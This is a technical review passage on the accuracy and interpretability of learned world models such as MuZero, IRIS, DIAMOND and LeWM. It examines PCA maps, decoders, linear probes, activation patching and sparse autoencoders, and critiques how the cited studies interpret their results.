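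On one reading of these findings, the model is as accurate as it needs to be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarises the approach as keeping a model correct about values even when it is wrong about observations. The best support for this reading comes from Go, where MuZero's learned model matched a perfect one even when searches took up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. If the model had been wrong about important moves, longer searches should have exposed the errors. In Atari games, improvement stopped at around 100 simulations, and much longer searches lowered the scores only slightly.

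He and colleagues used far smaller agents than MuZero's Go player. Their Cart Pole agents had network layers of 16 units and trained in about three hours on eight processors, whereas the Go player used 1,000 specialised chips just to generate games. The size of the errors could well be different in a larger system. The dependence on the training policy is less likely to be an effect of scale, because the loss is computed only on actions that the agent took. Wide exploration and a large store of old games would reduce the problem, and the results in Go suggest that they can reduce it a great deal.

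He et al.'s experiments support the claim that a small MuZero cannot plan from scratch in its own model. The pessimistic reading is that the model is of little use for policies unlike the agent's own. He et al. speculate that it may help mainly by giving the networks a richer way to represent values and policies, and not by letting the agent discover better ones. But the experiments do not show that the model is useless for improving a policy, since moderate improvements, repeated over training, could add up to a large one. Hamrick et al.'s figures suggest that MuZero makes progress this way.

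The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes MuZero as learning a value-equivalent model. That accurately describes the goal of training, but anyone who calls the trained model value-equivalent should list the policies for which this holds. In the games that He and colleagues tested, it held only over short horizons, even for the agent's own policy.

New goals are a harder case than new policies, and neither group tested them. Judging by the loss, if the aim of Catch changed to avoiding the ball, the old latent state would probably still work, because it has to distinguish catches from misses. Only the reward, value and policy predictions would need retraining. If the new rule were to catch the ball only while a certain star is lit, the latent state might contain nothing about the star, and retraining the predictions could not recover that information. He et al. expect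 that losses with a richer signal, such as reconstruction or consistency between latent states, may generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

The same limits apply to anyone inspecting the model. Checking what MuZero predicts after a move it would never play means evaluating an unfamiliar policy, for which its predictions are least reliable. A strange prediction on such a branch may reveal an error that has no effect on play, because the prior keeps the search away from it. On the branches that the search does visit, a latent state can support a good decision without corresponding to any legal position.

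## Turning latent states into maps and pictures

Researchers have visualized MuZero's latent states in two ways. A map plots each latent state as a point, showing which states the encoder places close together and where a rollout goes. A decoder turns each latent state into a picture of a board or screen, which a person can compare with the real one. But a map can put two very different latent states in the same spot, and a decoder can omit something the latent state contains or draw something it does not.

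### Flattening latent states with principal component analysis

A latent state with 32 numbers is a point in a space with 32 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat plane that preserves as much of the variation among such points as possible, and drops every point onto it. It starts from a large sample of latent states and subtracts their average, m. It then finds the direction u₁ in which the sample varies most, and the direction u₂, at right angles to u₁, in which it varies most after that. A latent state z appears on the map at

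(u₁ · (z − m), u₂ · (z − m)).

Adding a third direction gives a three-dimensional map. The method also gives the share of the total variance that the map keeps, but a map with a high share can still leave out information that matters for decisions. Suppose that, for balls at one height in Catch, the latent state has three numbers: the ball's column, the paddle's column, and the ball's direction as −1 or 1. If all three vary independently and evenly, each column has a variance of 33.25 and the ball's direction has a variance of 1. A two-dimensional map then keeps the two columns and drops the ball's direction. It preserves 98.5% of the variance, but a ball moving left and a ball moving right land on the same point, even though the paddle may need to move in opposite directions to catch them.

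PCA can make this mistake in only one direction. Dropping points onto a plane can shorten the distance between them but never lengthen it, so two points that are far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the latent space. Two points that are close together on the map may be far apart in the latent space. (This assumes that both axes of the map use the same scale as the latent space.)

Non-linear methods have no such guarantee. A popular one, t-SNE, arranges points so that near neighbours tend to stay together, but it can split a continuous group or place unrelated groups side by side. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced LeWM in *LeWorldModel*, where they use t-SNE to map latent states from PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They read the map as evidence that the latent space preserves neighbourhoods and relative positions. Because t-SNE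 is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, the map is better evidence for preserved neighbourhoods than for preserved relative positions.

### Maps of MuZero in a small control task

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues made the first maps of MuZero's latent states in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021). They chose PCA because a non-linear method might distort the structure of the learned model. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Two numbers, the car's position and velocity, completely describe the environment's state. The latent state had four numbers, so PCA had to remove only one dimension to produce a three-dimensional map.

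Before training, all latent states were in almost the same place, and they spread out as the agent learned. De Vries and colleagues drew stripes across a chart of positions and velocities and traced where the trained encoder placed each stripe in the latent space. The chart became a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. MuZero had largely recovered the two-dimensional state space, although its loss never compares a latent state with the car's position or velocity.

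The map also grouped states by value, with low values at one end and high values at the other. On the original chart, states with high and low values often lie next to each other, because a small difference in speed can decide whether the car reaches the top or has to roll back. The encoder placed such states far apart. De Vries and colleagues conclude that it groups states that are "dynamically close", meaning that the car can get from one to the other quickly. A simpler explanation is that the encoder groups states by value because MuZero has to predict value. The two explanations can't be told apart in MountainCar because the game has one starting region and one goal, so states a few steps apart usually have similar values, as de Vries and colleagues acknowledge.

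Some of the map's shape comes from MuZero's design. MuZero rescales every latent state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. With four numbers, this leaves only two free to vary. All latent states therefore lie on twelve squares, one for each choice of smallest and largest number. Some folds in the map may be the edges of these squares. De Vries and colleagues saw the latent numbers cluster at 0 and 1 and identified the rescaling as the cause.

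### Where predicted states go

De Vries and colleagues' most important finding is that the states predicted in a rollout can occupy a completely different region of the map from the encoded real states. They drew a successful run on the map twice, first by encoding every real state along the way, then by encoding only the starting state and applying the dynamics network with the same actions. The two paths separated, and the same thing happened repeatedly in other runs.

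The gap between predicted and encoded states must exist in the latent space itself, since PCA cannot create distance. It may be larger than it looks, because de Vries and colleagues fitted the map's axes to the encoded states, so the map would hide any drift in directions in which those states barely vary. The gap is not necessarily a fault, since MuZero's loss only requires predicted states to give the right rewards, values and policies.

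A second experiment tested whether the predicted states were still useful. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" the agents, showing them the real state only at intervals so that they had to rely on their own predictions in between. All the agents kept solving MountainCar with up to ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps. Predicted states can therefore be far from the encoded ones on the map and still support good decisions, at least for a while.

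De Vries and colleagues also tried to close the gap with two additions to the loss. The first, a form of consistency loss, pulled each predicted state towards the encoding of the real next state, and the second trained a decoder to recover the real state from each predicted one. Both brought the paths closer together, especially the first, and both made the agent learn faster in MountainCar without changing its final score. One agent with the consistency loss could play blindfolded for 200 steps, the full length of an episode, but de Vries and colleagues ran this test only once per agent. In CartPole, where rewards are frequent, neither addition improved the results.

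These maps work best for small latent states. De Vries and colleagues write that it would not make sense to map the representation of an Atari game into three dimensions. Each latent state in MuZero's original Atari agent contains 9,216 numbers, so a three-dimensional map would discard nearly all of the directions in which two states can differ.

### Training a decoder with MuZero

A decoder can use every number in the latent state. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added one to MuZero and trained it on five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku on a 15 × 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In Gomoku, the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The full loss was

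L = L_MuZero + λ_d L_d + λ_c L_c.

L_d measures the difference between the real observations and those decoded from the encoded state and from each of the five predicted states that follow it in training. Its weight, λ_d, was 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games, whose screens are harder to reconstruct. The consistency loss, L_c, had a weight of 1 in the Atari games and was switched off in the board games.

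To test whether the decoder affected play, Guei and colleagues trained a second agent with λ_d = 0 for each game. The board-game results are Elo ratings from 200 games against this second agent, whose rating they fixed at 1,000. The Atari results are average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
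| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points is a clear advantage, equivalent to winning about 62% of games, but it probably doesn't come from the decoder. When Guei and colleagues trained Go agents with eight combinations of weights for the two added losses, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so the decoder has no consistent effect on playing strength. It may still change the latent states, since very different latent states can support equally good play.

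### Pictures that blur along a rollout

Guei and colleagues first decoded states that came directly from the encoder. For positions like those at the end of training, the decoder placed the stones correctly in both board games. In the Atari games, it drew most outlines correctly but was less accurate with small moving objects, blurring the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and omitting the ball in Breakout. Pictures of positions from the beginning of training were worse, with stones in the wrong places and bricks and ghosts missing. The agent had played badly at that stage, so the fully trained networks rarely encountered such positions.

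Guei and colleagues then ran the dynamics network forward and decoded its predictions after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The Go and Gomoku boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated faster. Depending on the game, the score, the paddle, the bricks, the ghosts or the ball became blurry or changed. They attribute the difference mainly to the visual complexity of Atari screens.

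The pictures beyond step five are harder to interpret because training unrolled the dynamics network for five steps, and the decoder learned only from encoded states and predictions up to five steps ahead. At step 20, the predicted latent state may no longer match the game, or it may still be usable but unlike the states the decoder was trained on. The blindfolded agents in MountainCar show that the second case is possible.

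Guei and colleagues also used PCA, but on the decoded pictures instead of the latent states. In the board games, the path of the decoded pictures stayed close to that of the real observations even when the model predicted the whole game from its first position. In the Atari games, it stayed close only when the model predicted five steps at a time. Because these maps combine errors from the encoder, the dynamics network and the decoder, they cannot confirm or refute the gap that de Vries and colleagues found between encoded and predicted latent states.

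Without using the decoder, Guei and colleagues compared the dynamics network's predicted latent states, policies and values with those that the encoder and prediction network produced from the real observations, across 500 games per group. The errors generally grew along a rollout, though in Breakout and Ms. Pacman they levelled off after about 100 steps. In Go, the errors alternated between smaller ones on the first player's moves and larger ones on the second player's.

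### A decoded search tree

Researchers can also use the decoder to inspect a search. Guei and colleagues ran MuZero's tree search from a Gomoku position near the end of a game and decoded the latent state at each node. Next to each decoded board, they drew the board that the rules would give.

In the examples Guei and colleagues show, the decoded boards matched the real ones at the root and at four legal positions. Because MuZero checks the rules only at the root, its search also reached five positions that could never occur in a game. In one, the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these five were blurry, which Guei and colleagues take as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with such positions. No correct picture exists for a stone on top of another stone, and the decoder never saw one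 in training, so a blurry image is about the best one could expect in that case.

The value estimates, however, remained sensible. White's late row of five did not change the predicted result, which remained a confident win for Black as the search went deeper. Positions beyond the end of the game make up more of the search tree as the end approaches and in larger searches, such as those with 1,600 simulations. If the model's values for these positions were wrong, its evaluations of the moves just before a win or a loss would be wrong too.

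Guei and colleagues had the model predict 500 games from the first position to the end, then continue for 100 more steps, and compared the predicted values with the actual results. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end and then got worse. Guei and colleagues call this surprising, although the original MuZero was trained to keep predicting the same value after a game had finished. If their version was too, its training covered at most five steps past the end, so the network generalised to about twice that length. It also did so after a rollout of 30 to 40 moves, the usual length of a Gomoku game.

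In this tree, some latent states that decoded into poor pictures of the board still produced correct values, so an inspector who judged the search by those pictures would have rejected correctly valued branches.

### Whether averaging cancels the errors

If predictions get worse with every step, it is not obvious why a search that relies on them plays well. Guei and colleagues suggest that averaging is part of the answer. Tree search scores an action by the average of all the values found below it. Suppose the action's true value is μ and the i-th value estimate has an error δᵢ. After n simulations, the average is

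μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)/n.

If some predicted values are too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel when the values are averaged. Guei and colleagues tested this by comparing the average value of N successive positions computed from predicted states with the average computed from encoded states. In Go, the two averages differed much less with N = 15 or 30 than with N = 1. They report a similar trend in Gomoku, where the errors levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging had no significant effect, and the predicted values were consistently too high or too low by a limited amount.

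They combine these observations with a standard theorem that tree search eventually finds the best action if its value estimates are correct on average. They assume that the error in a single value tends to grow with depth, and that the average error tends to shrink as the search adds more values. Both assumptions come from the experiments, and the second already contains most of the conclusion.

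The growth of errors with depth is the smaller problem. In the board games, Guei and colleagues found an average tree depth of about 15 with 400 simulations and about 30 with over 10,000. If errors are independent and proportional to depth, each error doubles, but averaging at least 25 times as many reduces the error of the average by a factor of five. The combined effect is to shrink that error to about 40% of its earlier size.

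A shared bias is more serious because averaging cannot remove it. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, but the model also overrates every state that follows one action by 0.1. Averaging over 400 simulations reduces the random error to 0.015 but leaves the bias at 0.1. If another action is better by 0.05, more simulations make the search pick the wrong action more reliably. Such biases are plausible, since all the states below an action come from the same predicted state. Search also returns most often to branches with high estimated values, so it collects more values from those that the model overrates. A bias that affects every action equally does no harm, which may be why the errors in Pong did not matter.

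The measurements also leave out any error that the value estimate makes for both predicted and encoded states, because they compare one with the other.

### Scores in very large searches

Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations, with performance at 400 as the baseline. In Go and Gomoku, the agent played better with more simulations. In Pong, the agent already achieved the best possible score, and the number of simulations made no difference. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harm the search when the dynamics network isn't accurate enough.

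The policy prior could also be part of the explanation. He et al. found that the prior keeps the search among actions that the learned model predicts more accurately. This protection weakens in large searches. Under MuZero's scoring rule, an untried action with a prior of 2% reaches a score of 1, the highest average value any action can have, after about 1,600 simulations, so the search will almost certainly try it. Running thousands of simulations would therefore make the search deeper and also bring in the unlikely actions that the model predicts worst. Neither group measured how much each effect contributes. A search with many simulations but a fixed maximum depth could help separate the two effects.

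### What a missing ball means

The ball is missing from the decoded Breakout frames, but MuZero's latent state must still have contained some information about where the ball was going. The agent's decisions depend on the screen only through the latent state, and without that information it could not have kept returning the ball and scored 359 points on average.

The latent state may not include the ball's current position. In Catch, the landing column and the number of steps left are enough for perfect play, but the ball could currently be in any of several columns, so no decoder could use this information alone to draw it in the right place. In Breakout, the latent state may similarly contain a good prediction of where the paddle should be, but not the ball's position. Alternatively, the latent state may contain the ball's position, but the decoder fails to draw it because a pixel loss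 gives small objects little weight.

Guei and colleagues tested different decoder weights, and their results suggest that the decoder is at least partly responsible. The table shows the Breakout agents that also used the consistency loss.

| Decoder weight λ_d | Average score | Decoded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | Mostly incorrect |
| 15 | 382 | Mostly incorrect |
| 25 | 359 | Much better |
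| 35 | 359 | Much better |

The agents with the worst pictures played at least as well as the others. Picture quality therefore depended on how strongly training favoured drawing, and was a poor indicator of whether the agent had the information it needed.

A higher weight also changes the latent states, because the decoder's loss flows back into the dynamics network and the encoder, which learn to supply details that improve the picture. Nothing in ordinary MuZero's training pushes it to encode a star that never affects the reward in Catch, but the decoder's loss does. If the star appears in the decoded picture, the agent trained with the decoder has encoded it, but an ordinary MuZero agent may not have. De Vries and colleagues demonstrated this effect by adding a decoder to MuZero in order to change its latent states, which moved the predicted paths closer to the encoded ones. Guei and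 colleagues' pictures come from MuZero agents trained with a decoder, and for Atari also with a consistency loss, so ordinary MuZero's latent states may contain less of the picture.

### Decoders trained on frozen states

Training the decoder after the model is finished avoids this problem. The encoder and the dynamics model stay frozen, so the decoder learns to read the latent states without altering them. Several studies from 2026 do this with LeWM and related models, which learn without a reconstruction loss. LeWM reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to 192 numbers, and Maes and colleagues found that a small decoder could recover the overall scene from them. In PushT, decoded rollouts closely followed the real movement of the agent and the block. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the rollouts showed the cube's movement correctly but lost the angle of the gripper. Probes, which test whether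 a known quantity can be read from the latent state, also did poorly on rotation. *H-JEPA* (2026) makes such comparisons more direct by fitting its probes and decoders to the same frozen latent states.

A detail missing from a decoded rollout may have been lost in the encoder, the decoder or the dynamics model. *LePlanner* (2026), which introduces a planner for LeWM, compares three rows of pictures: the real frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded rollout. Differences between the second and third rows point to the dynamics model, because the second row already includes the errors of the encoder and decoder.

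In one rollout of TwoRooms, where an agent has to pass through a doorway, the second row matched the first throughout. In the third row, the agent got stuck at the dividing wall while the real agent went through the door. The error therefore came from the dynamics model. The real agent still reached its goal, finishing 15.5 pixels from the target, just within the 16-pixel limit.

Differences between the first and second rows can come from the encoder as well as the decoder, because anything the encoder discards is also missing from the second row. *LePlanner* goes too far in attributing them all to the decoder. The test separates prediction errors from encoder and decoder errors, but it can't show whether the encoder discarded a missing ball or the decoder failed to draw it. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) uses the same comparison with a decoder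 that outputs physical quantities, such as positions and angles, instead of pixels. It fits the decoder only to encoded real observations, then measures how much the error increases when the input is a predicted state.

The quality of the decoder limits what the pictures can show. *LePlanner* compares each decoder's squared error with the error from always drawing the average frame. The TwoRooms decoder's error was 324 times lower than this baseline, but the PushT decoder's was only 3.7 times lower on new frames. The paper therefore uses the PushT pictures to judge the block's position and does not treat blur as evidence about the model.

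A decoder can also add details that are not in the latent state. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) decodes rollouts of scenes that contain irrelevant objects. In PushT, these objects nearly vanish from the predicted frames. In a task where a robot lifts an object, some of them appear in the wrong place, and the paper attributes this to decoder hallucination.

The risk is greater with decoders that generate realistic detail. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains a diffusion decoder, which removes noise in steps as DIAMOND does, to produce smooth video from latent features of every fourth frame. The decoder fills in the three frames between using what it has learned about typical motion. The video makes a prediction easier to watch, but the sharpness of the added frames does not show how much detail the latent features contain.

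A decoder can draw an object in the right place by guessing. A good Breakout player keeps the paddle near where the ball will come down, so a decoder could learn to draw the ball above the paddle without receiving any information about the ball. Testing the decoder on frames where the ball and paddle are far apart would expose this shortcut. If the decoder still draws the ball in the right place, the latent state must contain the ball's position.

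A latent state that contains enough information to reconstruct a picture of the scene does not guarantee good planning. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, trained decoders on frozen LeWM states in three environments and obtained increasingly accurate pictures. In planning tests, however, LeWM reached only 20% of the goals at the easiest level of TwoRoom and none at the four harder levels. The pictures came from encoded observations, so they did not test the rollouts the planner used. The planner also chose actions by the distance between latent states, and an accurate picture does not show whether a shorter distance means the agent is closer to its goal.

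## Reading game variables from latent states

A decoded picture shows a whole scene, but a person has to judge whether it is right. A probe measures how accurately a small predictor can recover one known quantity, such as the ball's column, from the latent state. Probing predates the current interest in world models. Researchers probed AlphaZero's network for chess concepts and found representations of board positions in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict the next move in records of Othello games. More recent studies have probed learned models of Atari games and edited their latent states to see whether the predictions change.

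### How a probe works

To probe a Catch agent for the ball's column, a researcher lets the agent play many rounds and saves the latent state z at every step, together with the true column y from the game's memory. The encoder stays frozen. The researcher then fits a linear probe,

ŷ = w · z + b,

choosing the weights w and the constant b so that the squared error is small, and tests it on rounds that played no part in the fitting. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead of a weighted sum.

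The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the true values in the test data. Suppose the ball's true columns in three test frames are 4, 10 and 16. Predictions of 5, 10 and 15 give 1 − 2/72 = 0.97. Predicting 10 every time gives 0. Predictions of 16, 10 and 4 give 1 − 288/72 = −3, because they are worse than always guessing the average.

A linear probe's R² cannot be below 0 on the data it was fitted to, but it can be on new data if the probe has learned chance patterns. With p inputs, n training frames and pure-noise labels, ordinary least squares has an expected R² of about −p/(n − p) on new frames, or about −1 for 4,096 inputs and 8,000 training frames.

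The test frames should come from different episodes than the training frames. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the test frames into the training data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes and kept each one whole, using 80% to train their probes and 20% to test them.

Interpreting a high score also requires baselines. A probe on the raw pixels shows whether the quantity was already easy to read from the screen, and a probe on an untrained network shows how much training added. The probe should fail if the researcher shuffles the labels so that each latent state gets the ball's column from another frame. A good score on shuffled labels would point to a mistake in the test.

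A linear probe can fail even when the latent state contains the information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of CartPole through a nonlinear function that preserves all the information. Linear probes then did poorly, while nonlinear probes still reached an R² of 1. Probe accuracy also depends on how the labels are defined. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2023 that nonlinear probes recovered Othello-GPT's board state much better than linear ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then obtained accurate linear probes by labelling each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

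### IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed the world models of IRIS and DIAMOND, two of the Atari agents that Alonso and colleagues compared. Since DIAMOND has no separate latent state, Zhang probed the intermediate layers of its image-denoising network. For each game, Zhang used 10,000 frames, took the true values from the console's memory, and tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation. The paper does not mention keeping all frames from an episode in the same fold. The table gives R² for Breakout, using the best layer of each model.

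| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
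| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

We can learn little about either model from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, since a linear probe does equally well on the raw pixels. The results from the models' latent states differ from the pixel results only for the ball.

The screen must contain the ball's position, because the models have no other source for it, even though the raw-pixel score was −1.31. In Catch, a linear probe could read the ball's column from the screen exactly by weighting each square above the paddle's row by its column number. In Breakout, 8,000 training frames were apparently too few for the probe to find such weights for a small object. The result therefore supports only the claim that both models make the ball's position easier to read than it is from pixels.

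The untrained network is a weak baseline, so beating it does not show how much of the result comes from training. The untrained network scored −1.14 on the paddle, which a probe can read almost perfectly from the pixels, so it must scramble or discard most of the picture. An untrained network that preserved more of the picture would be a fairer comparison.

An R² of 0.85 means a typical error of √(1 − 0.85) = 0.39 standard deviations, which in Catch would be 2.2 columns, enough to miss the ball. The vertical score of 0.58 corresponds to a typical error of 0.65 standard deviations, and Zhang does not explain why this score is so much lower. R² also does not show how the errors are distributed. A probe that found the ball exactly in 85% of frames and guessed the average in the rest would also score 0.85.

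A probe can even get a middling score on a variable that the latent state doesn't contain, by using a correlated one. Suppose the latent state in Catch contains the column where the ball will land but not the ball's current column. With three rows to go, the ball is three columns to the left or right of the landing column. Away from the walls, a probe that outputs the landing column has an average squared error of 9, while the variance of the ball's column is 33.25, so its R² is 0.73. A probe could also estimate the ball's position from the paddle's, as a decoder can, but this is an unlikely explanation in Breakout because the probe in Zhang's raw-pixel test recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly and still failed on the ball.

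Zhang describes the models' representations as approximately linear because nonlinear probes score only slightly higher than linear ones. The difference looks larger relative to the unexplained variance. For the ball's horizontal position, the nonlinear probe reduces that variance from 0.15 to 0.09 in IRIS and from 0.19 to 0.09 in DIAMOND. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scores −0.27 and the nonlinear probe 0.91. "Approximately linear" therefore describes IRIS and the middle of DIAMOND's network better than DIAMOND as a whole.

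In IRIS, most of the information about the ball comes from the encoder, which turns the image into codes. A probe scores 0.83 on the encoder's output and only 0.85 on the output of the transformer, which predicts the next codes. Zhang suggests that the encoder handles positions and the transformer handles change over time, which a probe of single frames cannot fully assess.

### Good probe scores in a poor model

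Probes did better on both models in Pong, which has fewer objects and no bricks. Linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND, and nonlinear probes reached 0.995 and 0.99.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained DIAMOND and four other agents, froze each agent's world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The original DIAMOND agent scored 19.7 in the real game, while the policy trained in its frozen model scored −9.6. For the other four agents, which included DreamerV3, the new policies scored between 15 and 40 points lower than the originals. When Lu and colleagues let an independent policy play inside the frozen models, DIAMOND's player paddle disappeared, DreamerV3's ball disappeared, and in another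 model the ball reversed direction for no reason. The contrast is large, although they trained only one copy of each agent and Zhang probed a different copy of DIAMOND.

The two results are compatible because Zhang's probes test the network's response to real frames, not what happens when the model has to continue from its own predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider isolated this limitation in CartPole by giving a planner the exact state and adding noise only to the predicted transitions. The probes' R² stayed at 1 while the planner's reward fell.

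### Shifting a latent state along a probe's direction

A probe shows that a quantity is readable, but the model may never use it. To test for use, a researcher can change the latent state and watch the predictions. The weights w of a linear probe define a direction in which the probe's answer rises fastest. Zhang shifted the hidden state h in the fifth layer of IRIS's transformer along this direction,

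h′ = h + αŵ,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and α is the size of the shift. Zhang then computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the shift. For the ball's column, the ball's height and the paddle, the correlation between the size of the shift and the KL divergence was 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions.

The correlation is much weaker evidence than it appears. The KL divergence is 0 when there is no shift and can never be negative, so for small shifts it grows roughly with the square of α, whatever the direction. For numbers spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between each number and its square is 0.97. A direction unrelated to the ball should therefore give about the same result, provided it affects the predictions at all. Zhang reports no test with random directions, which would have shown whether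 the ball direction is different.

The changes were small, and their sizes are more informative than the correlations. At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. In a separate test, Zhang replaced each of the 16 codes for an image in turn, and replacing the one that covers the score and some of the bricks gave a KL divergence above 1. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle than on the ball. However, a shift of α changes the probe's output by α times the length of w, which differs between probes, so the same α may correspond to many pixels for the paddle and few for the ball.

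A stronger test would check whether the prediction changes in the intended way. In the Catch example, the ball and paddle are in column 5, and the ball is three rows up and moving right. The researcher shifts the latent state just far enough for a probe to classify the ball as moving left. If the model uses the direction of this shift to represent the ball's movement, it should now predict the ball in column 4 on the next step and in column 2 when it lands. The value of moving the paddle left should rise from 0 to 0.81, and the predicted paddle position should be unaffected. Random shifts of the same length should not produce this pattern. The shifted state should also stay within the range of normal play, because a network's response to a latent state that never occurs may reveal little about how it normally works.

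### Copying values from another state

Activation patching avoids artificial shifts by copying internal values from one real run into another. The researcher runs the network on a clean state and on a corrupted one, such as the same Catch position with the ball moving the other way. Copying one part of the clean run into the corrupted run shows how much of the original behaviour that part restores. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, define the effect as

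(m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted),

where m is any measure of the output. If the probability of moving right is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after patching, the effect is 0.75. They limit the result to between 0 and 1, so a patch that makes the behaviour worse counts as having no effect.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies patching to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. The version studied has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so a patch can target one square. Leela normally also receives earlier positions, but this version was fine-tuned to need only the current board, which makes corrupted positions easier to construct.

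Challagundla and colleagues built software that applies probes, patching and similar methods to models with actions and rollouts. It can replay a recorded trajectory with an internal value changed and measure the effect on the model's predicted future, as the Catch test above requires. It includes adapters for Dreamer, PlaNet, IRIS and TD-MPC2, but their full demonstration uses I-JEPA, an image model without actions or rewards. Their analysis of a full-scale Dreamer is still in progress.

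### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only quantities that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for meaningful directions without labels. It takes a network's internal values x and computes a longer list of numbers z, called features, from which it rebuilds x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z.

Here σ is a function that sets many of the features to zero. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which applies the method to Othello-GPT, gives the standard loss,

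‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features at a time. The hope is that each feature then stands for one thing. If a 32-number latent state in Catch spread the ball's column across a dozen numbers, a sparse autoencoder might have one feature that is active only when the ball is near the left wall.

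Someone still has to work out what each feature means. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves at different skill levels. The chosen autoencoders have 16,384 features each. To test whether they capture chess structure, the study uses 93 labelled concepts, including 64 piece locations and 29 board properties such as checks and open files. For each concept, it finds the single feature that best separates positions with the concept from positions without it. With 16,384 candidates, a feature could match a rare concept by luck, so the best match needs checking on new positions. The study then changes selected features to steer the network's moves, which tests whether the network uses the information in those features as well as whether the information is present.

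Most of this work concerns networks that receive a board or a list of moves and predict a move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) similarly decomposes a Leela network and describes earlier work by Poupart, who compared Leela's features on good and bad lines of play. These networks have no separate dynamics model, so there are no predicted latent states to inspect. There is much less work on Dreamer. *Distilling Symbols from Black Box World Models*, an undated project write-up, proposes adding a sparsity penalty to an autoencoder to turn Dreamer's latent states into symbols that a conventional planner could use.

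### Doubts about the benchmarks

Sparse autoencoders can be judged on board games because the true position is always known. Karvonen and colleagues introduced a benchmark in 2024 that measures how well features match a list of board properties and how well they jointly reconstruct the board. However, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that these scores barely distinguish its own design from four others.

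Reconstruction can also be accurate without the features being simple. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight types of sparse autoencoder on Othello-GPT, at a common target of about 219 active features per input. An Othello board has 64 squares, so one feature per square would describe the position with far fewer. The study also reports "loss recovered", which replaces a layer's values with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how well the network still predicts moves:

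(H_SAE − H_0) / (H_clean − H_0).

H is the network's prediction error with the layer replaced by its reconstruction, set to zero, or left unchanged. Setting a whole layer to zero can greatly increase the error, which makes a high score easier to reach. If the error is 6 with the layer set to zero and 2 with it unchanged, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.4 recovers 90% of the loss, although the network predicts noticeably worse.

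Sparse autoencoders for language models have a different benchmark, SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its measures. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features that matter most to a probe for one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts still work. When 500 features were removed, autoencoders scored worse as they trained. Another measure tests whether removing features can correct a biased probe. On artificial data with known features, its score became negatively correlated with the autoencoder's true quality when many features were removed. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

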